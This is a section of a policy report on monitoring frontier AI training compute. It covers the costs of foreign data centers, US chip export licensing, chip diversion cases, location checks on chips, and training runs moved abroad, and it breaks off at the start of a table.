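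Sending out new weights used to be the bottleneck. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) cites an average of 14 minutes per round for a model of that size. In an example from Wei (2026), the transfer takes 1.3 seconds inside a cluster and 128 seconds over a 1 Gbit/s long-distance connection, while the machines need only 45 seconds to generate their answers.

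Each RL update is so small that about 99% of the weights stay the same after rounding to 16-bit numbers, so the developer can send just the ones that changed. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reduces the data sent by a factor of up to about 100 without altering the result. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL is cheaper than you think* describes a model with a checkpoint of about 1.1 TB and an average update 2% of that size. At 10 Gbit/s, sending the full checkpoint would take about 15 minutes, and sending the update about 17 seconds.

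Companies already train models across regions at large scale. Cursor's *Composer 2 technical report* describes a multi-region RL system for its coding model. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, and its training used three regions with AI chips and four with ordinary processors, according to machinelearningatscale's *Cursor Composer 2 report deep dive*.

For monitoring, RL is a bigger problem than split pretraining. If a 130 MW RL run had INTELLECT-2's four-to-one ratio, about 104 MW could be used to generate answers at sites in several countries, leaving 26 MW at the site that updates the weights. The generating sites would be doing inference, so even a meter of the kind Kimpson and colleagues tested would probably classify them as serving customers.

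### Heat, water and unreliable grids

Training uses more electricity in a hot climate. In a Kazakh winter, outside air can carry away the heat from 100 MW of computing equipment, and fans and pumps might need 5 MW. On a summer afternoon in the Gulf, the same equipment may also need chillers, which work like large refrigerators. A chiller that removes four units of heat for each unit of electricity would use another 25 MW, raising the total by 24%, from 105 to 130 MW.

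That is close to a worst case, since the chillers can run less in cooler months. Many new AI racks also use liquid cooling that works with fairly warm water, which reduces the need for chillers. Johor has no cool season, but its afternoons are milder than the Gulf's. The penalty helps monitors, because a hot site needs more power and more visible cooling equipment for the same training run.

Evaporating water is an alternative to chillers, though it works less well in humid air. Each kilowatt-hour of heat evaporates about 1.5 liters, so removing all the heat from the 450 GWh run this way would take about 670 million liters. In a desert, that water could come from desalination. A modern plant uses about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 liters, so producing the water would add only about 0.5% to the run's electricity. Water may still be a local political problem, especially where farms and households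 depend on the same rivers.

Occasional short power cuts delay a training run only slightly. If the site saves a checkpoint every hour, an outage destroys half an hour of work on average. Allowing another hour for each restart, a 145-day run would lose 15 hours to ten outages, plus the time without power. Regular rationing would cause a longer delay. If the grid operator cut the site off for four hours every evening, the run would take 174 days even with instant restarts.

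Spreading the run across neighboring countries doesn't necessarily protect it from power outages. In January 2022, a single grid failure blacked out parts of Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan. A developer can install its own generators, but these are large, hot and easy to see.

### Repairs

Delays from broken equipment are the hardest to predict. For their simulations, Douillard and colleagues assumed that each chip is interrupted once a year on average, a deliberately harsh rate. A site with 100,000 chips would then have an interruption every five minutes, or about 40,000 during the run. Software can handle most of these by restarting the affected machines, but some need a technician and a spare part.

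Suppose one interruption in 20 requires a repair that takes an eight-chip server out of service. Two-day repairs would leave about 220 chips idle at any time, which hardly matters, but month-long repairs would leave 3,300 idle. That is 3.3% of the site, about as much as Nvidia lost by splitting a training run between two locations 1,000 km apart.

Repair time depends on whether the country has enough trained technicians, whether the operator keeps spares on site, and how long replacements spend in customs or waiting for an export license. Repairs are probably faster in Johor, which has many data centers and is next to Singapore, than in a country building its first large AI site. No formula gives the repair time, so a developer would have to get the figure from the operator or measure it during the run.

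## Cost models: what a foreign site adds to or takes off the bill

An AI data center costs about as much to own in Abu Dhabi as in Texas, because most of the money goes on chips, which have similar prices everywhere. Countries differ more in how soon a site can open, and a few months of delay can cancel several years of savings on electricity.

### Where the money goes

The owner pays most of the bill before the site opens. Bank of America estimates that IT equipment (chips, servers and networking) makes up about 80% of the capital cost of a current AI data center, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Epoch AI's estimate is closer to 70%. The rest goes to engineering, construction, electrical equipment, generators and cooling. Land accounts for about 1%, even if a 100 MW site takes up 250 acres.

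Owners also replace chips and servers sooner than anything else, every three to six years, because newer ones do more work for the money. A building may last 15 years, so over 12 years an owner with a four-year cycle buys one building and three sets of chips.

Electricity costs far less than the IT equipment. A 100 MW site at full load uses 876 GWh a year, which costs about $66 million at 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the American price that Phillips-Robins and colleagues use. The investment firm New Street Research estimates that the yearly loss in value of the IT equipment is about seven times the electricity bill, even assuming fairly high power costs.

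Construction wages, permit fees and rents vary a lot between countries, but they all come out of the small part of the budget that isn't spent on chips. India has much lower building costs than the United States but ranks below it in the Carnegie study because projects take longer in India.

### The Carnegie model

Phillips-Robins and colleagues model a new 100 MW site in each of ten countries: the UAE, India, South Korea, the United States, Canada, Australia, Finland, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Each site uses Nvidia's GB200 chips and belongs to a large technology company that pays for it out of profits.

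For each country, the model estimates when the site opens and then forecasts twelve years of income, running costs, taxes and chip purchases. It adds a resale value of eight times average annual earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. The total, discounted at 6% a year after inflation, is the site's life-cycle value, which is about $10 billion for the American site.

Each chip earns $10 per hour of use and is in use 70% of the time. The lowest advertised price for renting one on demand was $10.50 an hour in May 2026. A full site takes in nearly $200 million a month at first, which implies about 39,000 chips, but rents fall as better chips come out.

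Those inputs explain why delay is expensive. If a project worth *V* opens *d* years late and everything else stays the same, all its income and costs move back by *d* years. At a discount rate *r*, the owner loses

$$L = V\left(1 - \frac{1}{(1+r)^{d}}\right).$$

With *V* at $10 billion and *r* at 6%, a one-month delay costs about $48 million and a one-year delay $566 million. The full model gives $543 million for a year. Because it discounts in annual steps, its results are slightly uneven, and a six-month delay costs more than half as much as a twelve-month one.

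| Change to the American site | Loss in life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| Opens 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opens 12 months late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Opens 6 months late | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
| Opens 3 months late | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
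| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

The electricity rows also show the most that cheap power could save. Doubling the price adds roughly $441 million, the whole electricity bill, so free power would save the same amount. That is less than the cost of opening a year late. The extra cost of expensive power has no upper limit, and British industrial prices, for example, are about three times the American level.

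The UAE ranks first, with a life-cycle value 3.5% above that of the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that before the war with Iran, a typical project there took 22 months from approval to its first working chips, compared with 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. By the formula above, finishing two months sooner adds about 1% to a site's value. Most of the UAE's lead must therefore come from taxes and other costs, or from the model's use of annual time steps.

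India would rise from fifth place to second if its projects took a year less. A planned tax holiday for foreign-owned AI data centers, which the main results leave out, might also move it ahead of the United States. Projects in South Korea are slow, but cloud companies charged 23% more there for an older generation of chips in January 2026, so a Korean site may earn more than the model assumes.

The model has no site in Southeast or Central Asia. The International Energy Agency reports a wait of under three years for a grid connection in Malaysia, compared with one to three years in the United States. If a site in Johor opened a year later than one in Texas, its owner would lose about the amount in the 12-month row of the table. The waiting time in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan is unclear.

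The model is good evidence that the United States and the UAE are close, but weak evidence about which is ahead, because the ranking is sensitive to opening dates and revenue. An American site that opened nine months sooner would overtake the Emirati one, while one that opened a year late would drop to fifth. The 22-month figure depends largely on Epoch AI's forecast that the first phase of Stargate UAE would not be complete before late 2027 or early 2028. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines outside the United States. They also find that 5% more revenue would raise a site's value by about 8.5%, more than twice the UAE's lead.

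### How the war changed the Gulf's position

The main results leave out the war, in which Iran struck data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), which two of the Carnegie researchers helped write for the online law and security journal Just Security, accounts for it. The paper assumes that construction takes six months longer, that shipping disruption adds 10% to the cost of building everything except IT equipment, and that war insurance costs 0.5% of the capital cost each year. Under these assumptions, which it calls relatively conservative, it concludes that an Emirati site would probably earn less than an American one.

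The June study uses the same assumptions for its short-war scenario, which puts the UAE 1.7% below the United States. Its long-war scenario assumes a one-year delay, a 20% rise in construction costs and annual insurance costs of 1% of capital. The UAE then falls to sixth place, 7.8% behind.

Insurance is the least certain of these inputs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war cover in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. If that is an annual price, it is 5% of the insured value, so a budget of 0.5% would cover only a tenth of the site. Insurers were also limiting how much cover they sold. Some financial measures of risk in the Gulf have stabilized since the fighting began, and the price of cover may have fallen. But insuring a whole site at the peak price would have cost far more than either scenario allows.

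Staff may also become harder to find. Just Security cites a report that only about 15% of AI specialists in the UAE were educated in the country, while over half of those in Singapore and Saudi Arabia were educated locally, and foreign specialists can leave. Satellite images nevertheless suggested that work on Stargate UAE was continuing.

### A 100 MW site at home and abroad

A worked example shows how little of the bill depends on the country. The site has about 39,000 GB200 chips. The electricity price, the discount rate and the 70% share for IT equipment come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and the Gulf site has the short-war costs. The other inputs are assumptions:

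- The American site costs $4 billion to build and equip, a round figure.
- Chips last four years and everything else lasts 15.
- Staff and maintenance cost $40 million a year.
- Both sites run at full load, pay the same for electricity and need the same amount of cooling.

| Yearly cost, in millions of dollars | United States | UAE, short war |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other IT equipment | 700 | 700 |
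| Buildings, power equipment and cooling | 80 | 88 |
| Finance at 6% | 152 | 156 |
| Electricity | 66 | 66 |
| Staff and maintenance | 40 | 40 |
| War insurance | 0 | 21 |
| **Total before tax** | **1,038** | **1,071** |

The Gulf site costs $33 million a year more, or about 3%. Half-price electricity would cancel the difference. But with insurance at 5% of the capital cost, the gap would grow to about 21%, and even free electricity would not close it.

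Each month of delay adds about $48 million, so a six-month delay costs about $290 million. The extra $33 million a year, discounted over twelve years, comes to about $280 million. Together these costs are nearly 6% of the site's value, close to the UAE's 5.2-point drop in the full model, from 3.5% above the United States to 1.7% below.

The $48 million is probably an underestimate for a company that already has its chips. The formula assumes that the owner can postpone buying them, which is often true because chips usually arrive at the end of construction. If the chips are already in a warehouse, each month spent waiting, whether for an export license or a transformer, uses up $58 million of their four-year life, and the owner loses up to $200 million in rent. A company competing to release the best model may also lose customers.

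If a GB200 does the work of about two and a half H100s, this site could finish the 5×10^26 FLOP run from earlier sections in about five months. The run's share of the yearly costs would be about $420 million in the United States and $13 million more in the Gulf. Electricity would account for about $27 million.

A developer could rent the chips instead. At $10 an hour, the run would cost about $1.4 billion, although large customers get discounts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that cloud prices for the previous generation of chips were within 10% of each other in most of the countries they studied, so a developer that rents has little to gain from moving abroad unless the foreign site has free capacity sooner.

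These numbers also suggest when power monitoring would push developers abroad. Suppose that meters and annual reports cost a site $1 million a year, which is probably a high estimate. That is a tenth of one percent of its yearly costs, too little to justify moving a $4 billion project. An inspection rule that delayed the grid connection by three months would cost about $145 million, enough to make another country attractive. A coalition that wants to keep developers inside its territory should worry much more about slow approvals than about reporting costs. A cap on the size of training runs could also push developers abroad, since a developer might accept a large extra cost to do a run that its home state had forbidden.

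### The proposed American tax

On 20 November 2026 President Trump announced that American companies building data centers abroad would face "a tremendous tax". He gave no rate, start date or list of companies, and acknowledged that he hadn't yet told his officials. Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that he first said companies would not be allowed to build abroad, then that they could if they paid, and then that his administration would stop a project in Finland.

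Trump did not name the company in Finland. Google had announced a €13 billion investment there in September, according to *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026). The White House repeated his remarks in its summary of the press conference, but none of its releases that day set out a policy, and no order or bill appears to have followed by early December.

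The legal basis is also uncertain. *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) points out that the Constitution gives Congress the power to impose federal taxes, and that Trump didn't say whether he would ask it to. Democrats had just won control of Congress in the midterm elections (ABC News, *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers*, 2026), so a bill would need Democratic votes.

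Even a moderate tax could change where companies build. The UAE's prewar advantage of 3.5% was worth about $350 million, so a one-time tax of 9% on the $4 billion site would have erased it. A company that could open a site abroad a year sooner than at home would still gain by doing so until the tax reached about 14%.

Much would depend on whom the tax covered. Trump spoke of companies that build. If a law covered only those companies, an American developer could avoid the tax by renting from a foreign owner such as G42. That would make monitoring harder, because Washington has no authority over a foreign owner. But to collect the tax, the government would need to know what each company had built and where, and a register of foreign sites would be useful to a monitoring coalition if the tax authorities could share it.

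The case for building with foreign partners starts with how hard it is to build at home. In September, Trump said Google chose Finland because the company thought American permits were too hard to get, according to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026). American voters have since made permits harder to get. Bragg reports that they favored limits on data centers in 52 of 53 ballot measures through November 2026. If that opposition adds a year to a typical American project, the Carnegie model puts four other countries ahead of the United States, and a tax on foreign sites would not shorten the delay.

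In *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem*, Duncan, Constant and colleagues (2026) propose global partnerships. They also argue that companies and elected officials have to rebuild public trust in AI at home for the United States to keep its lead over China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues likewise think no single democracy can build all the infrastructure it needs. They want governments to steer construction toward other democracies, for example by giving them better access to chips, so their argument supports a site in Finland or Canada much more than one in the Gulf.

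Foreign partners can be slow too. *Google told to halt work on Finnish data centers* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Finnish authorities told Google to stop work in October because it had cleared an estimated 250,000 trees before the environmental review was finished. By the formula above, a six-month stoppage at a 100 MW site would cost as much as the wartime delay in the UAE.

### The price of losing lawful access

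All these figures are for an open site, whose owner buys chips legally, sells to anyone and can get insurance. A developer that breaks export rules, or whose host state comes under sanctions, faces further costs that can easily exceed the 3% in the worked example.

Chips are the largest cost. Paying middlemen 10% more for IT equipment would raise the owner's yearly costs by about $80 million, more than the whole electricity bill. The owner would also have to find a new supply of chips every four years. If it bought its first set legally and then lost access to new ones, it would have a working site with aging chips, which might be enough for one training run but not for a twelve-year business.

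Losing customers hurts a commercial site even more. If the cost model's result for a revenue gain also applies to a loss, losing 5% of revenue costs about $850 million, nearly as much as opening 18 months late. A company that trains for its own use doesn't need tenants, but it still needs buyers for the finished AI model, and sanctions could shut it out of its largest markets.

Financing would also cost more. Raising the discount rate from 6% to 12% adds about $166 million a year to the cost of the worked example. Lenders may refuse to lend at all if nobody will insure the building.

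Commercial developers therefore have strong reasons to keep a foreign site legal, and a legal site leaves purchase records, loan documents and insurance policies that outsiders may be able to examine. A government training a model for its own military can pay for the site from its budget, bear the risk itself and do without customers. Higher prices would deter such a government much less than a shortage of chips would.

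## Licensing records: who can get the chips, and on what terms

A US export license is often the earliest official record of a large AI site in another country, because the buyer needs it before the chips can ship. But the record exists only where the US requires a license. In 2026, the US stopped requiring licenses for the largest buyers in the UAE and started requiring them for most buyers in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

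### How American law follows a chip abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted exports of AI chips since October 2022. It revised the restrictions a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The restrictions also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan, need US permission even when shipped directly from there to Riyadh.

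BIS ranks chips by total processing performance (TPP), the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The top category, 3A090.a, starts at a TPP of 4,800 for data-center chips, or lower if the chip's performance is high relative to its area. Some weaker chips fall into a second category, 3A090.b.

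US export rules also sort countries into groups. Group A:5 contains close allies, and D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan are in D:1, a list based on national security concerns, while Saudi Arabia and Qatar are in D:4, which concerns missile technology. Exporting a top-category chip to a country in any of these three D groups requires a license unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6, another favored group.

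The buyer's headquarters can matter more than the location of the data center. BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country needs a license wherever it operates. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Johor therefore needed a license even when a Malaysian company there did not.

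Chinese companies may find it easier to get chips at home than abroad. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, BIS reviews exports to China of chips like Nvidia's H200 case by case, but presumes it will refuse Chinese-headquartered companies that want them for sites in other countries. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half the volume that goes to American customers, and the buyer has to screen its remote users.

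The controls still apply after delivery. Sending a chip on to a third country is a re-export, and giving it to a new user in the same country is an in-country transfer. Either can require another license. Part 744 of the regulations adds restrictions on particular users and uses, which can apply even where exports to the destination would otherwise need no license.

### What a license shows before the power comes on

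A license application lists the final recipient, the quantity and the intended use. An official can use the quantity to estimate the site's power demand before the site connects to the grid. The 100 MW site in the cost model held about 39,000 GB200 chips, so each chip accounted for about 2.6 kilowatts, including cooling.

OC Media, a news site covering the Caucasus, reported that Washington approved exports in November 2025 to a 100 MW site in Armenia by Firebird, an American AI start-up. The approval came five months after the project was announced and at least four months before the site was due to draw much power, since Firebird expected the first phase to start operating between April and June 2026.

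Firebird has a larger project in Kazakhstan. In June, Pokidaev's *Kazakhstan Data Center Valley Attracts Firebird and NVIDIA Partnership* (2026) reported that the company and Nvidia had joined plans for a computing hub in the Pavlodar region, with investment of up to $10 billion. By early November, Firebird had a license for 45,000 Grace Blackwell chips, according to AiSeek's *Firebird.ai Secures Nvidia Licence for 45,000 GPUs in Kazakhstan* (2026). AiSeek publishes machine-written summaries, and this one uses only one source, so the number needs confirmation.

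If it is right, the license covers about 112,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the worked example, with a demand of around 115 MW. Construction of the first phase is still under way. The Government of Kazakhstan plans to install 100,000 chips, and under the license the US government has agreed to supply less than half of them.

A license only permits a shipment, and the buyer may take fewer chips than it allows, or none. US law generally keeps license applications confidential, so unless the US government shares them, the other members of a monitoring coalition would have to rely on company announcements and press reports.

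### From the Diffusion Rule to the Gulf approvals

American officials have changed their minds several times about how many countries to require chip export licenses for. In autumn 2024, BIS opened its validated end-user program to foreign data centers. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a data center that met strict physical and cybersecurity requirements could receive chips under a general authorization, without a separate license for each export.

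The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone much further, with a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. The Trump administration announced two days before the deadline that it would not enforce the rule. The rule's main attraction for monitoring was its reach, since it would have produced records for countries such as Malaysia, where most buyers then needed no license.

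After the AI Diffusion Rule was withdrawn, older country-group restrictions still applied to the Gulf. President Trump's May 2025 visit produced an agreement for the UAE to buy up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. The first licenses covered only American companies with data centers in the country and left out G42, the state-backed owner of Stargate UAE.

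In November 2025, the US approved chip sales to G42 and its Saudi counterpart, Humain. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported that each could buy the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". That was enough for about 100 MW each. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had talked of 600,000 over three years. Just Security reports that only a first batch of unknown size had reached G42 by July 2026, fourteen months after the May 2025 agreement.

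### The July 2026 exemption for the UAE

On 10 July BIS took the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4 and put it in A:5. But the text of the rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), doesn't give the whole country an exemption. AI chips still need a license unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list, which has three parts:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
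- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Other companies can ask to join, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide. BIS also intends to look favorably on license applications involving the Emirati investment company MGX.

The government no longer reviews each sale to the approved buyers, so it no longer learns in advance how many chips they want and where. G42's security and reporting conditions lapsed along with the license requirement. The limits on remote use by Chinese customers also lapsed because, as Just Security points out, they existed only as license conditions. BIS expects about 50 fewer license applications a year across all types of goods, which is a small saving in paperwork compared with the loss of information about some of the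 world's largest planned AI sites.

Some oversight remains, as BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and approved companies are still subject to Part 744. Goods leaving the United States generally still have to appear in a government export database, but it won't show servers shipped directly from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi.

Just Security describes the new access to chips that G42 and the Emirati government have as near-unfettered. That is fair for now, but G42's approval lasts less than nine months. If G42 and Core42 haven't become American companies by the April deadline, they will have to apply again.

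### Renting chips from a distance

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid most of these rules by renting computing power. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014. A data center in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and let a Chinese developer train on them from Beijing, because no chip entered China.

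BIS closed much of the gap on 19 November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. If the data center takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the license. Owners or operators of data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

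The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP. That is about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, which would draw roughly 1 MW and take more than 50 years to finish the example run. The legal threshold is therefore far below both the scale of frontier training and the 10 MW that satellites can detect.

Operators have to add up capacity across "linked" data centers, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This prevents them from getting around the threshold by simply splitting capacity between such sites. But two sites training one model with a low-communication method might exchange updates only every few minutes, and it is unclear whether they would count as linked. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media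 users. These systems run on the same kinds of chips as language models, so BIS will have to find out what a customer is computing as well as who the customer is.

In the UAE, the November rule restores part of what lapsed in July. The new control is in Part 744, which still applies to companies on the Emirati approved list, so G42 can't freely rent a large cluster to a Chinese developer. But G42 has no general duty to report on its sites, and its suppliers need a license only if they know about the Chinese use. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, so a supplier can't rely on not asking.

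### The rules in December 2026

The November rule also began requiring licenses for chips going to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the exporter files reports.

| Country | Is a license needed for top-category chips? | Known approvals | Known waiting time |
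|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Yes, except for the approved list | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s for G42 in November 2025; no fixed limit for approved buyers since July 2026 | About 6 months from the 2025 agreement to G42's approval; now 30 days for a decision on joining the list |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s for Humain | About 6 months from Trump's visit to approval |
| Qatar | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
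| Kazakhstan | Yes | 45,000 Grace Blackwell chips, according to AiSeek | About 4 months from announcement to reported license |
| Uzbekistan | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia | Yes since 19 November 2026, except for American companies whose suppliers report | Unclear | Too early to tell |

The waiting times start from public announcements because application dates are confidential. They may also leave out delays after approval, such as G42's slow deliveries.

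The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) predicts that the rule will hurt Chinese companies that train their models in Malaysia and Thailand. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) reports that the exemption could give American cloud companies an advantage over other data center operators in Thailand. If the American companies gain market share, more of the region's computing will belong to companies that the US government can order to disclose it.

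The two exemptions for American companies differ in their reporting requirements. When Microsoft receives chips in Johor, its supplier has to report to BIS, but the July rule sets no comparable condition for Microsoft's chips in Abu Dhabi. Washington would therefore have a better record of the same chips at Microsoft's site in Malaysia than at its site in Abu Dhabi, even though it trusts Malaysia less.

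### Where diverted chips have gone

Evidence that buyers pass chips on to China has grown quickly. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) summarizes five American prosecutions with 14 defendants. Some have pleaded guilty, but many of the details are still allegations.

The largest number comes from the indictment over equipment from the server maker Super Micro Computer, which is not a defendant. In August 2025 the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw non-working dummies and that the real equipment had already gone to China. One broker has pleaded guilty to four counts, and a co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty. In a separate Taiwanese case, prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China.

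A server of this type usually holds eight chips. The 74 servers would contain 592 chips, equivalent to perhaps 1,500 H100s, or 1.5% of the total in the worked example. The 2,107 servers would hold nearly 17,000 chips, enough to matter to a large developer, although it is unclear how many reached China.

The Super Micro case also shows how power data could help enforce a license. If the servers held H100s, they would need about 22 MW when running, while dummy servers need almost nothing. An inspector with a few months of electricity bills would have had good reason to doubt the count. Low power use wouldn't prove diversion, since buyers sometimes store chips while they wait for a building, but it would justify a second visit.

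Other disclosures in the autumn of 2026 concern buyers whose Chinese connections were hard to see. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that both companies had Chinese owners. Some of the chips were then leased or sold to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Such ownership could weaken the new exemption for American companies, depending largely on whether the owner counts as a parent company headquartered in China or is, for example, a Chinese citizen who owns an American firm directly.

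*Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports on purchases by institutions that US law specifically restricts. It also covers Megaspeed International, a fast-growing Singapore company. House Democrats want records that would show whether US officials mishandled an investigation of Megaspeed, according to *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026).

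Nvidia may have missed warning signs. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that US officials found gaps in the company's checks on its customers. At the end of November Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who will report to its chief executive and board.

Given these cases, license records are best treated as a list of places to check. They are good evidence that someone wanted a cluster of a certain size in a certain country, but weaker evidence that the cluster is still there a year later.

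### Checking where a chip is

A location check would let the seller or a government confirm where a chip is without sending an inspector. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have required advanced chips to have this check before export and made exporters report suspected diversion. Later that year, Nvidia said it was developing monitoring software that customers could choose to install.

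The usual design depends on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. If the round trip takes *t* seconds and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip can be no farther away than

$$d_{\max} = \frac{v\,t}{2}.$$

Signals travel through optical fiber at 200,000 km per second, so a chip that answers a query from Singapore within 5 milliseconds is within 500 km. Even over a radio link at the full speed of light, the limit would be 750 km, which includes Johor and excludes all of mainland China. An operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's key and answers from a different machine, so the key needs strong protection.

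A chip that stays offline doesn't reply. There may be an innocent reason, but if 10,000 chips at one site stop replying in the same week, the supplier knows which site to visit.

Location checks do little about remote use, because a chip in Johor returns the same location whether its customer is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. The November rule makes data centers and exporters investigate who owns their customers, which is slower and depends on people filling out paperwork honestly. A government that wanted to follow a relocated training run would need to know where the chips were and who owned the customer, and would also need some evidence of what the chips were computing.

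### Chinese chips as an alternative

A holdout that can't get American chips may be able to buy Chinese ones, which need no license from BIS. Kazakhstan, for example, is dealing with both American-led and Chinese-led AI initiatives, according to AiSeek. To discourage buyers, Washington warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export rules, because their production had probably involved American technology.

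Supply is a bigger obstacle. A senior Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. One 910C has roughly four-fifths the computing power of an H100, so the planned output would equal about 480,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects the DayOne Nusajaya campus in Malaysia alone to have about that much computing power. Huawei also planned newer chips for 2026, which would raise its total, but Chinese developers want most of what it can make.

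A single run like the one in the worked example would need about 125,000 of the 910C chips, roughly a fifth of the planned annual output. The Chinese government could probably equip one friendly country for one frontier-scale run if it wanted to, but its own developers would have fewer chips.

The resulting site would not appear in American licensing records, but outsiders could detect it more easily because it would need more power and cooling equipment. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei's 384-chip system draws about 560 kilowatts, or nearly 1.5 kilowatts per chip before cooling. The site would therefore need around 180 MW plus cooling, compared with 130 MW in total for H100s. At the same utilization, the run would use more than 600 GWh.

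### Influence against oversight

Supporters of looser rules argue that selling chips gives the United States a say in how other countries use them. A country that builds on Nvidia hardware also needs American software, spare parts and, every few years, new chips. The July rule describes the UAE as a close military and commercial partner with its own export controls. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*, adds that the UAE is increasingly important to Washington's strategy toward Iran and that American technology companies stand to earn more.

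Just Security argues that Washington gave up control over computing and got no visible security commitments in return. The US government now has less information and less legal authority in the Gulf, which could make it harder to protect model weights. Other Gulf governments will probably ask for the same treatment. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become mostly American-owned, which would give Washington more oversight, but this has not happened yet.

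The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Dependence on American chips gives Washington influence over a buyer for several years, as the hardware ages and needs replacing. But it gives Washington little influence over a 145-day training run on chips that have already arrived. The best time to influence such a run is before delivery, when the supplier can still require the buyer to declare the site, report its power use and admit inspectors. In July the United States gave up the opportunity to set those conditions for its largest Emirati customers.

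BIS can still change the approved list, and it can add obligations quickly, as it did in the November rule. If G42 becomes an American company, the US government will be able to regulate it as one, which would be more durable than conditions on individual shipments. If it doesn't, BIS will have another chance to ask for the site information that the old licenses could have required when G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027.

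## Observed cases: data centers and training runs that have moved abroad

In the clearest cases of AI training moving abroad, Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia because US export rules kept the same chips out of China. These cases are good evidence that relocation works, but poor evidence of how many developers would relocate to escape power monitoring, since no known training run has moved for that reason.

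The likely host countries are at different stages of development. Johor, in southern Malaysia, already has one of the world's larger AI sites, while most of the known capacity in the Gulf and Central Asia was still planned or under construction in early December 2026.

| Place | Operating | Under construction | Announced | Frontier training there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
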